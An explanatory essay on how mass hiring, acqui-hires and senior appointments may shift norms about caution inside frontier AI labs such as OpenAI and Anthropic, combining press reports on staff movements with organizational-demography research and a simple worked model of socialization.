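# How mass hiring and acqui-hires affect caution inside AI labs

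## What are hiring waves and acqui-hires, and how could they bring in a culture?

A frontier AI lab is a company, or a unit of one, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Some of them grew from small groups of researchers into large employers within a few years. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and by November 2026 it had more than 5,000 staff, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). Fortune had reported a headcount of 2,500 earlier that year, in the week the company filed confidentially for its stock market listing. If both figures are right, at least half of Anthropic's staff in November had joined since the filing.

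Growth at that speed matters for safety because a lab's caution depends on its people as well as its rules. Norms about caution are shared expectations, separate from written policy, about when to delay, test further, object or stop because of risk. Even when a policy requires a set of tests before release, norms determine whether an engineer who sees an odd result on the last evening feels free to delay the release. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) uses the related term "risk culture" and says that senior managers make the major decisions on risk, but people several levels below them create, influence and observe it.

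A cohort is a group of people who joined an organisation in the same period or from the same former employer. The founding cohort is the founders and the staff who joined before a lab's first large commercial success, which at OpenAI was ChatGPT, launched at the end of 2022.

### How groups of people arrive

In a hiring wave, a lab recruits many people one by one over a short period. *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound* (Goldman, 2024) reports that hundreds of people joined OpenAI in such a wave in the year and a half after ChatGPT's release, often with backgrounds in product, sales and marketing. Earlier employees had come from AI research or the AI safety community and had joined what was then a non-commercial research lab.

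An acqui-hire is the purchase of a company mainly to employ its people. Fortune (2012) described engineers as the main assets changing hands in such deals. The legal scholar Sawicki writes in *Buying Teams* that, typically, a public technology firm buys the start-up, discards most of its assets and keeps the engineers. A simple example is Google's purchase of Sparrow, a small company with an email app for the iPhone. The host of Carnegie Council's *The Ethics of "Acqui-hires"* (2012) had paid for the app and learned after the deal that it would not last much longer.

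A company that wants another firm's engineers could simply offer them jobs, especially in California, where employers generally cannot enforce clauses that stop staff from joining a competitor. Coyle and Polsky (2013), in *Acqui-hiring*, argue that buyers purchase the whole firm instead because of social norms, and because the structure of these deals lowers both their perceived and actual costs, partly through tax. Not every purchase of a small firm is an acqui-hire. For example, when OpenAI's deployment arm moved to buy Northslope, an applied-AI firm, in July 2026, Dina (2026), in *OpenAI buys Northslope to sell AI adoption, not models*, presented the deal as a bet on helping businesses use AI. The distinction matters less here, because the staff of such a firm bring their habits with them whatever the buyer's motive.

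In a license-and-hire deal, also called a reverse acqui-hire, a larger firm hires a start-up's leaders and many of its staff and pays to license its technology, while the start-up survives as a separate company. Tech Brew's *Windsurf drama shows how poaching is a new norm for AI deals* gives Google's deal with the coding start-up Windsurf as one of several examples. In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost the whole team of Inflection, the maker of the chatbot Pi, and took a non-exclusive licence to its technology. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviewed the deal as a merger. In its *Summary of phase 1 decision*, the CMA found that having the team and the technology together meant the former Inflection staff could continue their old product roadmap inside Microsoft. That finding concerns product plans and doesn't establish whether the team also brought its views about risk.

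### One launch decision, five routes

Suppose a lab plans to release a model on Thursday, but on Monday a safety test gives an ambiguous result. The lab can ship on schedule or spend three more weeks testing. Lab staff were arguing over a larger version of this choice in November 2026. In *AI*, the newsletter writer Parekh (2026) relays an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, which found that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most capable internal models. New hires could sway such a decision through their number, the habits they bring, their rank, the departures they prompt and the signal that hiring them sends.

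The simplest way new hires could bring in a culture is through their numbers. People deciding on a launch hear from colleagues, who comment on the draft plan, talk over lunch and complain in the chat channel. If half of those colleagues came from jobs where a missed date was the worst thing that could happen, the people deciding will hear a lot about the risk of missing the date. This effect is weak where a handful of executives decide alone, because even thousands of new colleagues then have no say in the decision.

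Habits are routines that people follow without much thought. Someone from a consumer app company may be used to releasing a product to a few users, watching, and withdrawing it if something breaks. That person will propose the same at an AI lab, perhaps without having any view on AI risk. Someone from an aircraft maker may ask who signed off the test. Habits should survive best when a whole team moves together. *회사 안 사고 핵심팀만 쏙… 빅테크서 확산하는 ‘인재 인수’*, an article by 이 in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, attributes the appeal of such hires to speed, because people who have already built a product together bring much of their way of working with them and the buyer need not divide up roles from scratch. The effect on the buyer's culture then depends a lot on integration, which is how far the buyer merges the team into its own structure rather than leaving it autonomous. A team that stays apart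 probably keeps its habits for longer, but it has fewer colleagues to pass them to.

A single hire can change a lab's culture if that person is senior enough to decide whether a product launches. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of Inflection, became chief executive of Microsoft AI straight away and took charge of Copilot, Bing and Edge, as 이 notes. Leaders also arrive through individual hires. Mint's *Who is Cat Wu?* reports that Catherine Wu, who had helped to build Anthropic's coding tool, took a leadership role in OpenAI's core products team in November 2026, days after she quit. People move to Anthropic too. Haranas (2026), in *Anthropic’s 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026*, lists co-founders of OpenAI and xAI and Microsoft's president of AI platform among the year's recruits. According to *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, the "tone at the top", meaning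 what senior leaders communicate about risk, ultimately drives every aspect of culture. If that is right, a few senior hires affect culture more than a large intake of juniors. The paper takes its concepts here from banking supervision and aviation, so for AI labs the claim is a reasonable guess.

New arrivals may also prompt existing staff to leave, including people who would have asked for more time. In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led OpenAI's team on controlling future superhuman AI systems, both left, and the policy researcher Gretchen Krueger announced her departure. Leike said as he left that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Goldman suggests that a clash between the old research culture and the new commercial staff may explain some of OpenAI's troubles at the time, but she does not show that anyone resigned because of the newcomers, and she suspects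 that the tone of the chief executive, Sam Altman, also contributed. Leaders who turn towards products will tend to hire product people and disappoint safety people in the same months, so arrivals and exits can both rise without one causing the other.

Staff draw conclusions from who the lab hires. A researcher who has watched it take on forty sales managers since the spring may expect a request for three more weeks to be badly received, and so never make it. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey in which 82% of "AI workers" had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking felt professionally risky. Of those asked for a reason, 40% named the fear of losing equity. A marketing agency ran the survey and "AI workers" is a loose category, so the percentages are weak evidence about frontier labs,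 though the motive is plausible.

Hiring can also signal that caution matters. Anthropic gives all candidates a culture interview, and one applicant told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that they were asked how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Another applicant wrote online that they had said this would not make them happy, and that the interviewer did not seem to like the answer. The question screens applicants, and it also shows them and the employees who ask it what the leaders value. It is unclear how long Anthropic has used the question. Two former employees told Axios that it was not previously part of the process, while anonymous posts place it in 2025. Another source said that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons.

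### Newcomers who are more careful

All five routes can also make a lab more cautious. Jacob Coxon had worked at OpenAI before he joined Anthropic, according to Reporter.gr's *Η AI καλπάζει τρομακτικά γρήγορα*. He resigned in September 2026 and accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. He was a recruit from a rival lab who wanted more caution than his employer showed. KSL's *'Gambling with our lives'* describes him as 27 and relatively junior, but Evan Hubinger, a more senior Anthropic employee, said publicly that Coxon was correct, so opinion did not divide neatly by seniority. This one case shows only that recruits are not always less cautious than the lab they join.

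Some habits that recruits bring from other industries would favour delay. David Robinson, who spent three and a half years at OpenAI and helped to draft its preparedness framework, its policy on severe risks, resigned in 2026 and published an essay on the company's culture. In People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*, he argues that the labs should model themselves on nuclear plants and large airports, which plan slowly and use several layers of safeguards in case someone makes a mistake. If he is right that the labs lack these habits, recruits from those industries might bring them.

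A founding cohort may also be too sure of itself. In groupthink, members of a cohesive group suppress doubts to keep agreement, and the group makes poor decisions as a result. This could plausibly happen in a lab of old friends with a shared mission. The blogger thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thinks that Anthropic works hard at its safety culture and that this shows among its technical staff. He has also met people there who expect to muddle through because they think they are better at operations than their rivals. Both longtime staff and recent hires could believe this. But a newcomer with no stake in the group's good opinion of itself might be the one who asks at the launch meeting what the ambiguous result means.

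### New people or changed minds

Suppose that in January most of a lab's staff would vote for the three weeks, but in December most would vote to ship. This could be a composition effect, a change in an organisation's average views that arises because different people now work there. Cautious people may have left and less cautious people joined, without anyone changing their mind. It could also be within-cohort change, a change in the views or conduct of people who were there all along. They may have changed their minds because a rival had overtaken the lab or because their shares had become valuable. We cannot tell from the two votes alone which of these happened. Choosing recruits more carefully would help with a composition effect, but not with a change of mind among existing staff.

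The number of newcomers and the departures of existing staff affect culture by changing who works at the lab, while rank and signals mostly affect people who are already there. Newcomers bring habits with them, and these become within-cohort change once longer-serving colleagues copy them. Newcomers also pick up the lab's existing norms from colleagues and managers, a process called socialization. Where socialization is strong enough, a lab could double in size without becoming less cautious. Amodei evidently counts on this. Fortune reports that he said in a February interview that he probably spends a third of his time, maybe 40%, on Anthropic's culture.

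It is hard to tell from outside whether that has been enough. Three former employees and two people familiar with the company told Nolan that growth has sometimes made it hard for Anthropic to preserve its early emphasis on safety. A composition effect, within-cohort change, or both could explain this. Anthropic listed its shares in the same year that all the new employees arrived, and its market value was about $1.76 trillion at the close of the first day's trading. The early employees' own interests were therefore shifting as the new employees joined.

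### The available evidence

Most of what outsiders know comes from journalists who talk to unnamed staff. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) drew on a dozen employees across several companies and on messages from a group chat of Anthropic workers after Coxon's resignation. Reports like this can establish that a dispute exists and what some of the people in it say. But sources choose to talk, some have grievances, and reports usually don't say when an unnamed source joined the company. The dispute may not be between old and new staff. The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026) relays a November 2026 Axios report in which researchers were on one side and management on the other.

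Named accounts such as Coxon's and Robinson's are easier to check, but they come disproportionately from people who left in protest. The companies give a different account. Responding to Robinson's criticism, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

Public letters reach more people. In July 2026, staff of several labs signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that asks for government help in building the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. Fortune (2026) names Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories, so support was not limited to junior staff. A 28 July copy of the list, saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026), has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Because people choose whether to sign, the count doesn't show what share of any cohort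 agrees.

Two studies come close to this question. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with researchers at frontier companies and universities. Every participant from a frontier company reported regular internal discussion of AI systems that improve AI systems, while academics had often given the idea little thought. The interviews compare workplaces, so they don't show whether early and late joiners at the same workplace differ. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies on their published documents, and gives xAI 50% for risk culture and 75% for a culture of speaking up. Those scores measure written policy, not norms about caution.

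A short search found no published study that measures norms about caution by cohort inside a frontier lab, though one may exist. Labs could also collect the data themselves. xAI's framework already provides for employee surveys, although they ask about future developments in AI, not employees' own readiness to object.

Scholars of hiring, mergers and hazardous industries can follow individuals from one employer to the next, or compare a plant's accidents before and after a takeover. Nobody outside a frontier AI lab can yet do the equivalent there, so the evidence has to come from research on other firms. An airline's managers can learn what a bad decision looks like from a long record of crashes and near misses, but people deciding whether to launch an AI model have much less to go on. A finding about how newcomers affect an airline may therefore not carry over to an AI lab.

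## Where have the labs' new staff come from?

The most detailed public figure concerns former Meta employees at OpenAI. *OpenAI Readies Itself for Its Facebook Era*, an October 2025 article in The Information, found that about 630 people who listed OpenAI as their current employer on LinkedIn had previously worked for Meta. That was about 20% of OpenAI's roughly 3,000 employees at the time. One employee said the former Meta staff had their own channel on OpenAI's Slack.

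The 20% is approximate because the 630 come from LinkedIn profiles, while the 3,000 appears to be OpenAI's whole staff. The true share could be higher, since the 630 leaves out people who have no profile or don't list Meta on it. It could also be lower, since some people don't update their profiles after leaving OpenAI.

A bigger difficulty is deciding who counts as a Meta person. Someone who interned at Meta for one summer counts the same as someone who ran a division there for ten years. A person who left Meta for Google and joined OpenAI six years later would appear in counts of both former Meta staff and former Google staff. Fidji Simo, who became OpenAI's chief executive of applications in 2025, spent a decade at Meta and rose to be head of Facebook, but she then ran the grocery delivery company Instacart. The Information treats her as one of the Meta group, while Business Insider, in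 an article quoted in Briefly's *Inside OpenAI's talent pipeline*, lists her as a hire from Instacart.

The count also doesn't show rank or function. A recruiter, an advertising engineer and a safety researcher who all once worked at Meta look the same in it, although they would have very different parts in a decision to delay a launch. Job adverts give some idea of function. OODA Loop's *The OpenAI Talent Exodus Gives Rivals an Opening* cites data from Lightcast, a company that tracks job adverts, showing that general research roles fell from 23% of OpenAI's postings in 2021 to 4.4% in 2024. Labs can approach researchers without advertising, and 4.4% of a much larger number of adverts may still be more research jobs than before. Even so, the figures suggest that most of the people OpenAI was looking for by 2024 were not general researchers.

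### The senior appointments from Meta

Several former Meta employees held senior posts at OpenAI in October 2025. The newsletter writer Parekh quotes The Information as naming four of them. Simo ran the applications business, where Vijaye Raji was chief technology officer. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela led recruiting, and Kate Rouch was in charge of marketing. Kevin Weil, another former Meta executive, had joined as chief product officer in 2024 but no longer held that post. The head of recruiting may affect a lab's culture more than his rank suggests, since he influences who is hired next. The four posts The Information named were all in products, marketing or recruiting, not safety research.

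Some of these people may since have left their posts. Simo still held hers in January 2026, when she announced a group of hires described below. CRN's *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI recruited the global chief marketing officer of ServiceNow, a business software company, so Rouch may have a successor. The list describes the situation in late 2025, when the number of people from Meta already worried some of their colleagues.

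### Big technology companies

Google has probably sent OpenAI more people than Meta has, although Meta has attracted the most comment. In the Business Insider article, Google accounts for roughly a quarter of OpenAI's hires over about three years, and Google, Meta, Apple and Microsoft together account for nearly half. TalentProfile's *OpenAI Talent Pipeline 2026* attributes the data to Live Data Technologies, a workforce data firm. Yu's *Career opportunities at OpenAI* says the firm tracked 1,300 LinkedIn profiles from January 2023 to March 2026. Yu leaves Google out of the group that accounts for "nearly half", probably by mistake, since both Briefly's quotation and TalentProfile's summary include it.

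These figures are hard to reconcile with The Information's 20% for Meta. If Google supplied a quarter of hires and the four companies together supplied a little under half, then Meta, Apple and Microsoft supplied a little under a quarter. Meta could have supplied 20% only if very few people came from Apple and Microsoft. More likely, Live Data Technologies looked at the last employer and The Information looked at any earlier employer. Live Data Technologies also counted people hired over a period, while The Information counted people employed on a given date. On either measure, large technology companies are the main known source of OpenAI's staff. More than half of the hires in the Business Insider data came from elsewhere, but the published summaries don't show where.

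In an older count, the data company LeadGenius examined the backgrounds of 736 OpenAI employees. The count apparently dates from early 2023, since LeadGenius' *How OpenAI poached top tier AI talent* refers to ChatGPT's first two months. Punks & Pinstripes' *OPEN AI Is Big Tech's Entrepreneur Exodus*, written by LeadGenius' partner in the analysis, lists 59 people from Google, 34 from Meta, 15 from Apple, 14 from Dropbox and 11 from Amazon. Those five companies supplied 133 people, or 18% of the staff examined. All hardware and software companies together, including small ones, supplied 389, a little over half. These figures don't support the article's conclusion that almost all of OpenAI's talent came from big technology companies.

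Former Meta staff made up under 5% of OpenAI in that count and, less than three years later, about 20%. Part of the rise may come from a difference in method, if LeadGenius recorded only each person's last employer, but that is unlikely to explain an increase from 34 people to 630. OpenAI's total staff grew about fourfold over the same period, so the number of former Meta employees almost certainly grew much faster than the company.

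OpenAI was already recruiting from big technology companies before the hiring wave. In early 2023 The Information reported that OpenAI had hired at least five Google AI employees in the months before ChatGPT's release, and that they were instrumental in getting the chatbot ready. A person's former employer is therefore a poor guide to whether they count as "old" or "new" staff at OpenAI.

There seems to be no comparable count for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. In the most recent general description of OpenAI's staff, from July 2026, The Information put the total at roughly 4,500 and noted that many of the technical people had worked at Google, DeepMind, Nvidia or Meta, but gave no percentages.

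The evidence for Anthropic consists of named individuals. TechRadar's *Google's head of data center design has jumped ship to Anthropic* lists about ten specialists whom Anthropic recruited from Google to build and run data centres. One of them, John M. Wilson, oversaw design and construction at Google for six years and was earlier an infrastructure director at NATO. Others work on electrical systems, energy supply and physical operations. Haranas adds the former leader of data centre construction at Meta. A count by former employer would include all of these people, though they will rarely have a say in whether a model is ready for release. About ten names are also too few to show what share of Anthropic's thousands of employees came from Google.

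### Finance

There is very little evidence on hiring from banks and trading firms. In the LeadGenius count, 39 of the 736 OpenAI employees, about 5%, came from financial services, including seven from JP Morgan, five from the trading app Robinhood and three from the bank UBS. Robinhood could just as well count as a technology company, and an engineer who maintained a bank's payment software may have had little to do with financial risk. The published summary has no separate figure for quantitative trading firms, whose staff build mathematical models for trading and would be obvious candidates for research jobs at a lab.

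That count is also more than three years old and covers only one lab. The other evidence appears to be only anecdotal. For example, Adebayo Ogunlesi, a senior managing director at the investment company BlackRock, sits on OpenAI's board but is not an employee. Finance may be an important source of staff for some labs, but public data don't currently show this or support the claim that hiring has brought a "Wall Street culture" into the labs.

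### Rival labs

Labs hire fewer people from each other than from big technology companies, but those hires tend to be more senior. The best-known case is Meta's recruiting for its "superintelligence" team in summer 2025. In *Meta’s “superintelligence” AI team appears to be largely made up of OpenAI*, Molla and Keegan relay a New York Times report that Meta approached more than 45 OpenAI researchers in June alone and offered starting packages as high as $100 million. At least four had accepted by the time of their article. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told staff that Sam Altman was being dishonest in suggesting that everyone received such offers. On 28 June Fortune carried a Bloomberg report of four more hires, including Jiahui Yu, who had led OpenAI's perception team. The total had reached at least ten by the time Sherwood News published *Two more top OpenAI researchers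 defect to Meta*, in which Altman predicts that Meta's approach will lead to "very deep cultural problems".

Ten people were about a third of one percent of OpenAI's staff, but they could be a large part of a new research team. Meta filled other places in it from Google, the voice start-up Sesame and Scale AI, a data company whose founder, Alexandr Wang, leads the team. Daniel Gross came from Safe Superintelligence, the start-up that Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI. According to Verdict's *AI startups are losing talent; Are defections the de facto?*, Meta had first tried to buy that company. A new team of such recruits has no founding cohort with settled norms about caution, although Meta as a whole has longer-serving staff and established habits.

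People have also moved in the other direction. OpenAI recruited the researcher Angela Fan from Meta, two engineers from xAI and a software executive from Tesla, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI hires Tesla, xAI, and Meta engineers*, which draws on an article in Wired. In 2026 it hired a prominent researcher from Meta's Superintelligence Labs, according to CRN. Meta also recruited three leaders of OpenAI's data centre programme, according to Bloomberg's *Former OpenAI Stargate Leaders Plan to Join Meta Platforms* (2026). Yu's article, which is not a strong source, says that people leaving OpenAI have gone to more than 150 organisations and that only Anthropic, Meta, Google and Thinking Machines Lab have taken more than 15 each.

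Anthropic has gained several well-known researchers from Google. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on predicting protein structures, announced in June 2026 that he would join after nearly nine years at DeepMind. Mint's *Google DeepMind loses Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic* calls him the third senior researcher to leave DeepMind in three months. Another of the three, Noam Shazeer, a co-lead of Google's Gemini model, went to OpenAI. Days later, Love, Mascarenhas and Metz reported in *Google poised to lose two more senior AI researchers to Anthropic* that Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel planned to follow Jumper. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, replied that people move between all the leading labs and that "we win our fair share of the top talent".

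The venture capital firm SignalFire calculated in 2025 that DeepMind engineers were nearly 11 times more likely to leave for Anthropic than Anthropic engineers were to leave for DeepMind, as cited in Outlook Business' *Google Set to Lose Two More Researchers to Anthropic*. The ratio doesn't show how many people moved. The ratio of moves would be the same if 11 engineers went to Anthropic and one to DeepMind as if 220 went one way and 20 the other, but the effect on Anthropic's culture would presumably be quite different. New hires can also start long after their moves are announced. Jumper will probably not start until 2027, because researchers based in Britain can face long non-compete agreements.

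People also leave Google for Anthropic for different reasons. Love and colleagues point out that Anthropic and OpenAI were both close to listing their shares, which gave even well-paid engineers the chance of a rare payday. They also report that Google had reassigned computing power from one of Shazeer's projects shortly before he left. But Arthur Conmy, a senior research engineer who left Google for Anthropic in the same week, said he was going there to work on AI safety. A count of hires by former employer would not distinguish him from a colleague who came for the shares.

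Some of the labs' new staff co-founded other labs. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, joined Anthropic's technical staff in 2024, according to Pasricha in *Pro Weekly*, and then became chief scientist of Thinking Machines Lab. Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, had worked at Tesla before he joined Anthropic in May 2026 from his own start-up, Eureka Labs. Both men were new to Anthropic but hardly outsiders to frontier AI research.

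### Former insiders who return

Some new staff have worked at the lab before. In September 2024, three OpenAI leaders announced on the same day that they were leaving: Mira Murati, the chief technology officer; Bob McGrew, the chief research officer; and Barret Zoph, who led post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a usable product. *A Flurry of Leadership Departures at OpenAI; Meta Flexes Its Advantage* (Palazzolo and Huang) describes how abruptly staff received the news. Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025, and Verdict estimates that she brought about 20 former OpenAI employees with her. Zoph became its chief technology officer.

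The group soon began to break up. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder, returned to Meta in October 2025. In January 2026 Simo announced that Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz were coming back to OpenAI. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, report that another researcher, Lia Guy, was also going to OpenAI. A former OpenAI researcher told them that the departures had more to do with money than anything else, but also mentioned earlier frustration at the start-up over unclear product plans.

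Realtid's *Hoppade av OpenAI för att starta rival*, a Swedish article that relays figures from Business Insider, gives a later total of 13 departures from Thinking Machines' 42-person founding team, including three of the six co-founders. Meta had hired seven people from the company, and OpenAI and xAI had also recruited there. Many early employees had just passed their first anniversary, when staff at technology companies commonly receive their first shares and can leave without forfeiting all their equity. Thinking Machines had still grown from just over 40 people to more than 150 in a year. Its recruits included the creator of PyTorch, a widely used AI programming tool, who came from Meta.

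Zoph may have moved again since January. Newcomer's *Hot AI Summer* (June 2026) lists him among prominent people who had changed firms, but that could refer to his return or to a later move.

A LinkedIn count would record Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz as hires from a rival start-up. But they already knew OpenAI's norms, at least as these stood when they left, and would need less introduction to the company than someone arriving after ten years at a bank. They did not return to the research division. According to Kahn and Goldman, Zoph was to report to Simo, who ran products, and the other two to Zoph. All three had worked at OpenAI and left before Simo joined.

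## How many newcomers does it take to shift a firm's norms?

OpenAI's 630 or so former Meta employees could change its norms a lot or hardly at all, depending on how many people leave, how quickly newcomers adapt and whose example they follow. Researchers have studied these factors in other kinds of firm since the 1980s as part of organizational demography, the study of how the make-up of a workforce affects what the organisation does.

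The Stanford professor Jeffrey Pfeffer set out the field in a 1983 article. He was interested in age, sex, education and length of service, but much of the later research concerns the last of these. Pfeffer reasoned that people who join at the same time get to know each other and come to think alike, so a firm with large gaps between its cohorts should have more conflict and lose more people. For example, two firms might each have 100 staff, with an average service of about five years. Firm A hired ten people a year for ten years, while Firm B hired 50 people ten years ago and another 50 last spring. On Pfeffer's reasoning, Firm B is more likely to split into two camps.

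### Harrison and Carroll's simulation

Pfeffer's approach did not explain how people joining and leaving change a culture. In their 2006 book *Culture and Demography in Organizations*, Harrison and Carroll study this with a computer simulation, the first version of which they published in 1991. The simulation has three components (hiring, socialization and turnover), and each simulated employee has a score for how well they fit the culture that managers want.

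Each round of the simulation begins with hiring. Recruits' scores vary, and a selective firm's recruits have a higher average score. LaPlante (2006), in an article for Stanford's business school, describes selectivity as how carefully managers choose workers who fit the culture, for example through personality tests or interviews with several employees.

After people join, managers pull their scores up towards the managers' ideal with measures such as training classes and bonuses. Colleagues pull a newcomer's score towards their own, which may be higher or lower. Scores also decay, so people gradually drift away from the culture if nobody reminds them of it.

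Finally, some people leave, either for reasons unrelated to culture or because they don't fit, which Harrison and Carroll call alienation. LaPlante explains that managers or colleagues may cause this by ignoring a person or giving them unpleasant work until they quit. The firm then hires again and the next round starts.

Harrison and Carroll found that a firm's culture usually reaches an equilibrium, even with high turnover and rapid growth. The average score falls when many newcomers arrive, then levels off because managers and colleagues keep teaching the norms to everyone there. They also found that culture is stronger in shrinking firms than in growing ones. A shrinking firm hires few people, so most of its staff have had years of exposure to its norms.

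A strong culture in this sense is one that matches what the managers want. In a lab whose managers care most about speed, a strong culture would be a hurried one, and hiring careful engineers from an aircraft maker would count as weakening it.

In a later version, Carroll and Harrison (2002), in *The dynamics of cultural influence networks*, let every employee influence every other. The influence between two people changed over time according to how similar they were. The starting pattern of influence was random in some runs and based on employees' cohorts in others. In the runs with cohort-based influence, the network became stronger and more equal as turnover rose, which helped keep the culture stable.

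All of these results come from simulated employees. Harrison and Carroll have also applied the model to mergers, where it seemed to suggest encouraging misfits to leave. When LaPlante asked about that advice, Carroll warned that it was "based on specific assumptions in a theoretical model". The same warning applies to the equilibrium finding, which makes it plausible that a lab's norms could survive a hiring wave, but someone would need to measure norms in real firms to show that they do.

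### Inferring culture from length of service

Firms know when each employee joined but rarely know what each thinks about risk, so researchers have often used the spread in length of service as a stand-in for the spread in culture. They reasoned that people who joined at different times have had different amounts of socialization, so their norms should differ.

In 1998, Carroll and Harrison used a simulation to check whether the spread in employees' length of service is a good stand-in for the spread in culture. A wider spread in one usually went with a wider spread in the other, but how closely depended on the circumstances. They also pointed out that arrivals and departures disrupt work by themselves, apart from any effect on culture. Suppose a lab hires hundreds of people and then releases a model with a serious fault. The newcomers may have cared less about testing, or everyone may have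 cared but nobody knew who was responsible for the last test after the reorganisation. The spread in length of service would be the same in both cases, so it couldn't be used to tell them apart.

Another problem is that researchers often measure the spread by dividing the standard deviation of length of service by the average. Two colleagues with one and three years' service get a value of 0.5, as do two with five and 15 years. At OpenAI in 2026, the first pair would both have joined after ChatGPT's release and the second pair before it, although nobody there could yet have 15 years' service.

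In *The Black Box of Organizational Demography*, Lawrence (1997) criticized the field more generally because researchers could publish a link between, say, similar lengths of service in a management team and the number of strategic changes it made without measuring anything that happened in between. Their explanation for the link might be right, but their data didn't test it.

Past colleagues can matter as well as present ones. In *The Longitudinal Effects of Group Tenure Composition on Turnover*, Sørensen followed senior managers at television stations. Managers who had spent their whole time in teams with mixed lengths of service were more likely to leave, while the current mix generally made no difference. A LinkedIn snapshot of a lab's staff would miss an effect like this because it doesn't show who worked together during the hiring wave.

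### A worked example

Harrison and Carroll's simulation is too complex to follow by hand. The much simpler version below is our own and uses invented numbers. It is based on the earlier example of the lab that must choose between shipping on Thursday and testing for three more weeks.

Let C be the average norm, which we can read as the share of staff who would vote for the three weeks. M is the managers' norm on the same scale, and c is the recruits' norm. Each year, socialization closes a fraction s of the gap between existing staff and managers. A fraction x of the staff leaves, and the workforce grows by a fraction g. Next year's average is then:

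C' = [(1 − x)(C + s(M − C)) + (g + x)c] / (1 + g)

The people who stay make up 1 − x of the old workforce, and they have moved part of the way towards the managers. The recruits number g + x, because the lab replaces everyone who left and fills the new posts. Dividing by 1 + g, the new size of the workforce, gives the average.

Suppose all the managers favour the three weeks (M = 1), but only 40% of recruits do (c = 0.4). Socialization closes 30% of the gap each year (s = 0.3), a tenth of the staff leaves (x = 0.1) and the lab doesn't grow (g = 0). The formula reduces to C' = 0.63C + 0.31, and C settles at 0.31/0.37, or about 0.84, so about 84% of the staff would keep voting for more testing even though most recruits arrive wanting to ship.

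Now suppose the lab triples in size in one year (g = 2). The people who stay become slightly more cautious on average, reaching 0.89, but they make up only 30% of the new workforce, so the overall average drops to 0.55. The drop is purely a composition effect. If growth then stops, socialization makes the newcomers more cautious, and the average recovers to about 0.76 after three years.

Suppose instead that the lab doesn't grow, but newcomers take the top posts and the managers' norm falls to 0.5. The table compares the two cases.

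| | Lab triples in year 1, then stops growing | New managers from year 1, no growth |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| After year 1 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| After year 2 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| After year 3 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| After year 4 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Long run | 0.84 | 0.47 |

The change of managers has a smaller effect at first, but it lasts. It works mainly through within-cohort change, as people who would have voted for the three weeks gradually adopt their new managers' view. A few senior appointments can shift the norm more than thousands of junior ones, because if the old managers stayed, the lab would have to triple in size every year indefinitely to bring the average down to 0.47.

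With these numbers, if the managers stayed the same, newcomers would have to make up about 80% of the staff to turn the vote in a single year. If only 20% of recruits favoured more testing, about 54% of the staff would be enough. If half or more of them favoured it, no number of recruits could turn the vote. We can therefore learn little from a headcount without some idea of the recruits' views.

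Careful recruitment also reduces the effect of growth. If 70% of recruits favoured the three weeks, the average before the tripling would be 0.92 and would fall only to 0.77. By this reasoning, Anthropic's culture interview would be valuable if it shows what people will do at a launch meeting and not just what they will say to get the job.

The importance of rank is partly built into the formula, because staff move towards the managers but not towards each other. Real newcomers ask the person at the next desk, who is probably also new after a firm triples its staff. Emery (2014), in *Opinion transmission in organizations*, studied when a shared opinion survives turnover by simulating a network in which colleagues advise each other. A model of that kind would give the number of newcomers more weight than the formula does.

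The formula also holds the strength of socialization constant, although managers may struggle to teach the norms to three times as many people. If s fell to 0.1 after the tripling and stayed there, the average would reach only 0.61 after three years and would never rise above 0.68. With no socialization, it would gradually fall to the recruits' 0.4, even in a lab that had stopped growing. Amodei's attention to culture makes sense if he thinks weaker socialization is the main danger. The average also matters little where a few executives make the decisions alone.

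### Who applies and who leaves

The worked example assumes that people leave at random and that recruits have the same views every year. The psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued in 1987 that neither is true of real organisations. According to his attraction-selection-attrition theory, people apply to organisations that seem to suit them, organisations choose applicants who seem to fit, and those who turn out not to fit leave, so the staff become more and more alike. *Modern Theories Part 2*, a chapter in the textbook *Organizational Communication*, covers the theory in its discussion of how organisations maintain their culture.

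Schneider's theory can explain why a founding cohort's norms last. The founders hire people like themselves, who then do the same. But commercial success can change who applies, because a famous lab with valuable shares attracts many people who would have applied to any successful technology company. Interviewers can turn them away, but after a year of rapid growth many of the interviewers are new too.

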